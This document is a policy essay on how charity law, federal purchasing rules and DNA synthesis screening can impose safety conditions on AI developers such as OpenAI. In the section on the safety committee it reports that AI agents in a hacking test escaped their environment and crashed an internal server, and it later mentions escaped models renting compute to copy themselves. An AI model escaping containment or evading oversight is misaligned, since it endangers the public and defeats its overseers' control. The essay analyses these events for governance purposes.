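OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could object because state law has her represent a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had a similar role because he supervises charities that hold assets in his state.

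Under pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI changed its plan so that the nonprofit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The California Department of Justice (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October. Jennings announced the next day that she would not object, in return for a similar list of commitments.

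The most important terms concern the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board, which can require OpenAI to take measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee also reviews safety practices in model development, and OpenAI promised a contract giving it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. That wording might let the committee stop a training run, which would meet the fourth demand as well as the third. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety matter.

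The committee is only partly independent. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. But most of them also sit on the nonprofit's board, and Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, argues in *The end of OpenAI’s nonprofit era* that this overlap weakens the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the company's directors. California required a second nonprofit-only director within a year, and OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, counts two such directors out of 11.

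The states also won rights to information. Senior OpenAI managers must be available to meet Bonta's office at least every quarter and tell it about the company's operations. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company, a change of mission or a move out of California. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine those transactions. These rights don't entitle him to test a model or to see its test results before launch.

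Neither attorney general can order the committee to act. If Bonta thought the committee had ignored a danger, he would have to go to court, perhaps arguing that the directors had betrayed the mission. The agreement names the San Francisco Superior Court for disputes but lists no circumstances in which the committee must stop a release.

### What the committee did in 2026

Kolter testified in May 2026, during the Musk v. Altman trial, that the committee had twice formally requested model delays. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that the company had not resisted. His testimony partly counters Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

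It is less clear that the states deserve the credit. A board resolution gave the committee its powers in September 2024, a year before the agreement, and the public does not know which models the committee delayed, when, or why. The agreement may mainly have made it harder for OpenAI to take those powers away.

The Hugging Face attack exposed a different weakness. A right of approval prevents little if the people who hold it do not know that a dangerous test is running. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by agents to the hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. The committee's members are part-time directors with no known staff of their own. OpenAI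 said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation.

The coalition Not For Private Gain raises another concern, about the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. The framework mostly covers models released outside the company. It omits the promise, in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level of danger. If the coalition is right, OpenAI could break that promise without violating SB 53. The directors' duty to consider only the mission would then be one of the few legal checks left on dangerous training. The coalition opposes OpenAI's structure, though, and a court might read SB 53 more broadly.

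Bonta has since acted, but under other laws. He opened an investigation after the attack and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the attack was foreseeable because the company chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*, 2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he considers risky (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found.

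The grounds Bonta announced, public nuisance and unfair or deceptive business practices, would apply equally to a company with no charity behind it. His suit avoids two weaknesses in Florida's, because he filed it after the attack and in the state where OpenAI has its headquarters.

The 2025 agreement is more durable than an executive order because both sides must consent in writing to end it, but a future attorney general could still consent. The nonprofit also keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board can decide to give up. The state would probably get notice, but the agreement doesn't expressly let it veto that decision. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights will survive OpenAI's planned share sale.

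### Conditions on federal purchases

A government that buys AI can ask for safety tests without supervising a company's charter. The Trump administration rewrote the rules for federal AI in April 2025, and one memorandum from the White House budget office requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. The term covers systems whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency without access to the underlying model can send the system questions and study the answers. The tests cover the agency's own use of AI, such as whether a system wrongly rejects benefit claims.

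A companion memorandum on purchasing tells agencies to stop suppliers from training public models on non-public government data without consent, and to avoid depending on a single supplier. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Guidance issued that December told agencies to get documents from suppliers, including model cards, which summarise what a model can do and how its developer tested it.

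Model cards partly meet the demand for disclosure, but developers usually publish them already. None of these four documents requires a supplier to test whether the underlying model can help with pathogens or hacking, or escape control. They give an agency that wants a model to summarise letters no reason to ask about virology. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause of January 2026 instead removed limits that a developer had set.

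A president could add a testing condition to federal contracts, which would raise the same legal question as the vaccine rule about how closely a condition must relate to the purchase. According to the Center for American Progress, earlier presidents used contracts to require companies to check their workers' immigration status, screen employees for conflicts of interest, offer paid sick leave, and disclose federal crimes that they know about. The disclosure rule is a useful model for AI because suppliers could be required to report dangerous test results in much the same way. However, challengers won court orders against President Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors' staff as well as his vaccine rule, so the power's long history does not guarantee that a new condition will survive.

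Developers could avoid purchasing conditions by declining government work. Anthropic's two-year agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most about 0.15 per cent of the money the company had on hand before its share sale. Purchasing conditions also do little about internal use, because a developer could sell the government a tested model and keep a more capable one for its own research.

Declining would cost a developer much more if the condition also applied to the government's other suppliers and grant recipients. Federal contractors employ one in five American workers, according to the Center for American Progress. If the president allowed contractors to use only models that CAISI had examined, a developer that refused examination would lose defence manufacturers and many banks and consultancies as customers, along with the agencies. The Center has also suggested extending federal AI safeguards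 to recipients of grants and loans, where the statutes governing the funding allow it. The government would have to explain to a court why buying aircraft efficiently requires the aircraft maker's chatbot to be safe on virology, and the answer is not obvious.

Purchasing rules are also easy to undo. The April 2025 memoranda replaced guidance that the Biden administration had issued about a year earlier, and Congress had no part in either decision.

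### Screening orders for DNA

The government has already attached a safety condition to its money in biology, and it put the duty on the buyer.

A student who wants to make a virus needs its genetic material as well as instructions. Laboratories can order DNA by sending a company the sequence as a text file, and the company builds the molecule and posts it. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) calls these suppliers the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists. Concern about them grew after 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

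Suppliers screen an order by checking who the customer is and using software to compare the order with "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software flags it, staff look for a legitimate reason, such as vaccine research, and can refuse the order or report it to the FBI.

Screening software that compares sequences can miss one rewritten to do the same job with different code. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in which some AI-redesigned proteins got past the software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies sent out fixes before the study appeared. Screening software therefore needs regular updates, as antivirus software does.

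The United States issued its first comprehensive screening guidance for gene synthesis suppliers in 2010, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. In 2024 the Biden White House made screening a condition of federal life-science funding. Trump ordered a stricter replacement in May 2025, and the White House published it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* compares the new policy with the 2024 framework.

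| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest stretch screened | 200 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| How suppliers qualify | Mostly by declaring that they comply | By using screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Benchtop machines that print DNA in a laboratory | Controls on their sale | Machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
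| Suspicious orders | Supplier reports them | Supplier and screener both report |

Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy only from suppliers that meet these standards, and the policy takes full effect in October 2027. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers and their software by trying to get dangerous orders past them.

The November policy's authority comes from the president's order and the government's power to set terms for its grants. A laboratory that breaks the terms can lose its funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university. A false claim of compliance can also lead to a suit under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. This gives the policy more legal force than any federal arrangement for testing models.

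### Why screening works whatever model an attacker uses

DNA screening meets none of the four demands because it places no requirements on AI developers, but it can still reduce the risk those demands are meant to reduce.

A biology filter protects people only from misuse of the model that has it. A student whom one developer refuses can try another, or download a model and remove its safeguards. But supplier checks apply whether the instructions came from an American model, a Chinese one, a stolen one or a textbook. The filter in the earlier example halved the chance of an epidemic from misuse of one model, while screening that stopped half of all attempts would halve it for every model on the market, including those that no American official can control.

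Attackers can also shop around for a supplier. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes targets for 2030 at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. More than 80 per cent of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If that second figure held among the companies that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would have about a 72 per cent chance of being caught. An attacker who knew which companies did not screen would have almost no chance of being caught, so the targets also call for keeping bad actors uncertain about which suppliers would let an order through.

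The November policy leaves that gap open because it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. If a student orders through a private account instead of a federally funded university laboratory, the checks apply only if the supplier chooses to screen everybody. Many suppliers may do so, since running two systems is awkward, but NTI notes that a company with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

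Three scientists told *Science* about other limits, as reported in Chinese in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Kevin Esvelt of MIT said an attacker could split an order into short pieces among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in use, and that there are other ways to alter DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get the money for its new duties. All three still thought the policy or screening worthwhile, and Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

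Foreign suppliers are a further gap, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that conditions on access to the American market could lead companies elsewhere to adopt screening without a treaty.

A later president could revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on its budget. Bills in both chambers of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would require nucleic acid synthesis screening by law, and NTI wants a combined version to cover every supplier. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI executives have an interest in placing the duty on another industry, but leaders of American DNA companies signed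 too.

Screening does nothing about a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, because there is no equivalent purchase to check. The closest is rented computing power, which an escaped model might need to run copies of itself, but millions of ordinary customers also rent it, and an order reveals little about what the customer will run.

### Whether the conditions carry over

These examples support the argument that legal powers obtained for one purpose can later be used for safety. Congress passed the False Claims Act during the Civil War to punish suppliers who cheated the army, and it now helps to enforce DNA screening. Jennings and Bonta used laws meant to protect charitable property to entrench a committee that can stop a model's release. In an agreement that also stressed jobs and tax revenue, OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California if its boards' legal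 duties allow. That promise makes it easier for a California judge to supervise how OpenAI trains its models.

These conditions, however, depend on a company needing something from the officials who impose them. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general because it had started as a charity and wanted to restructure. Google and Meta have never been charities, and no charity controls Anthropic, so the attorneys general have no similar approval to withhold from those companies. An FTC settlement is also limited, because it binds only the company that agrees to it.

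The reply holds for OpenAI's committee but not for DNA screening, which applies to a whole market because nearly every university laboratory wants federal money. Whether purchasing conditions would reach as far depends on whether they also bind the developer's customers or only the developer, which can turn down the contract.

A condition also has to fit the purpose of the power behind it. Safety was a proper subject for Jennings because OpenAI's own mission included it, and biosecurity was a proper subject for an order on biological research. A utility regulator would have a much weaker case for requiring a data centre's owner to test its models for virology capabilities as a condition of approving its power supply. The carry-over argument therefore applies to fewer powers than the examples suggest.

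Jennings and Bonta had the most influence before they agreed not to object. Afterwards they had only what the documents gave them. OpenAI's share sale may give Bonta another opening. If the sale requires the nonprofit to give up any important rights attached to its special shares, OpenAI must notify him at least 21 days before the nonprofit consents. He could use that time to ask for a staffed committee that learns of dangerous tests before they start.
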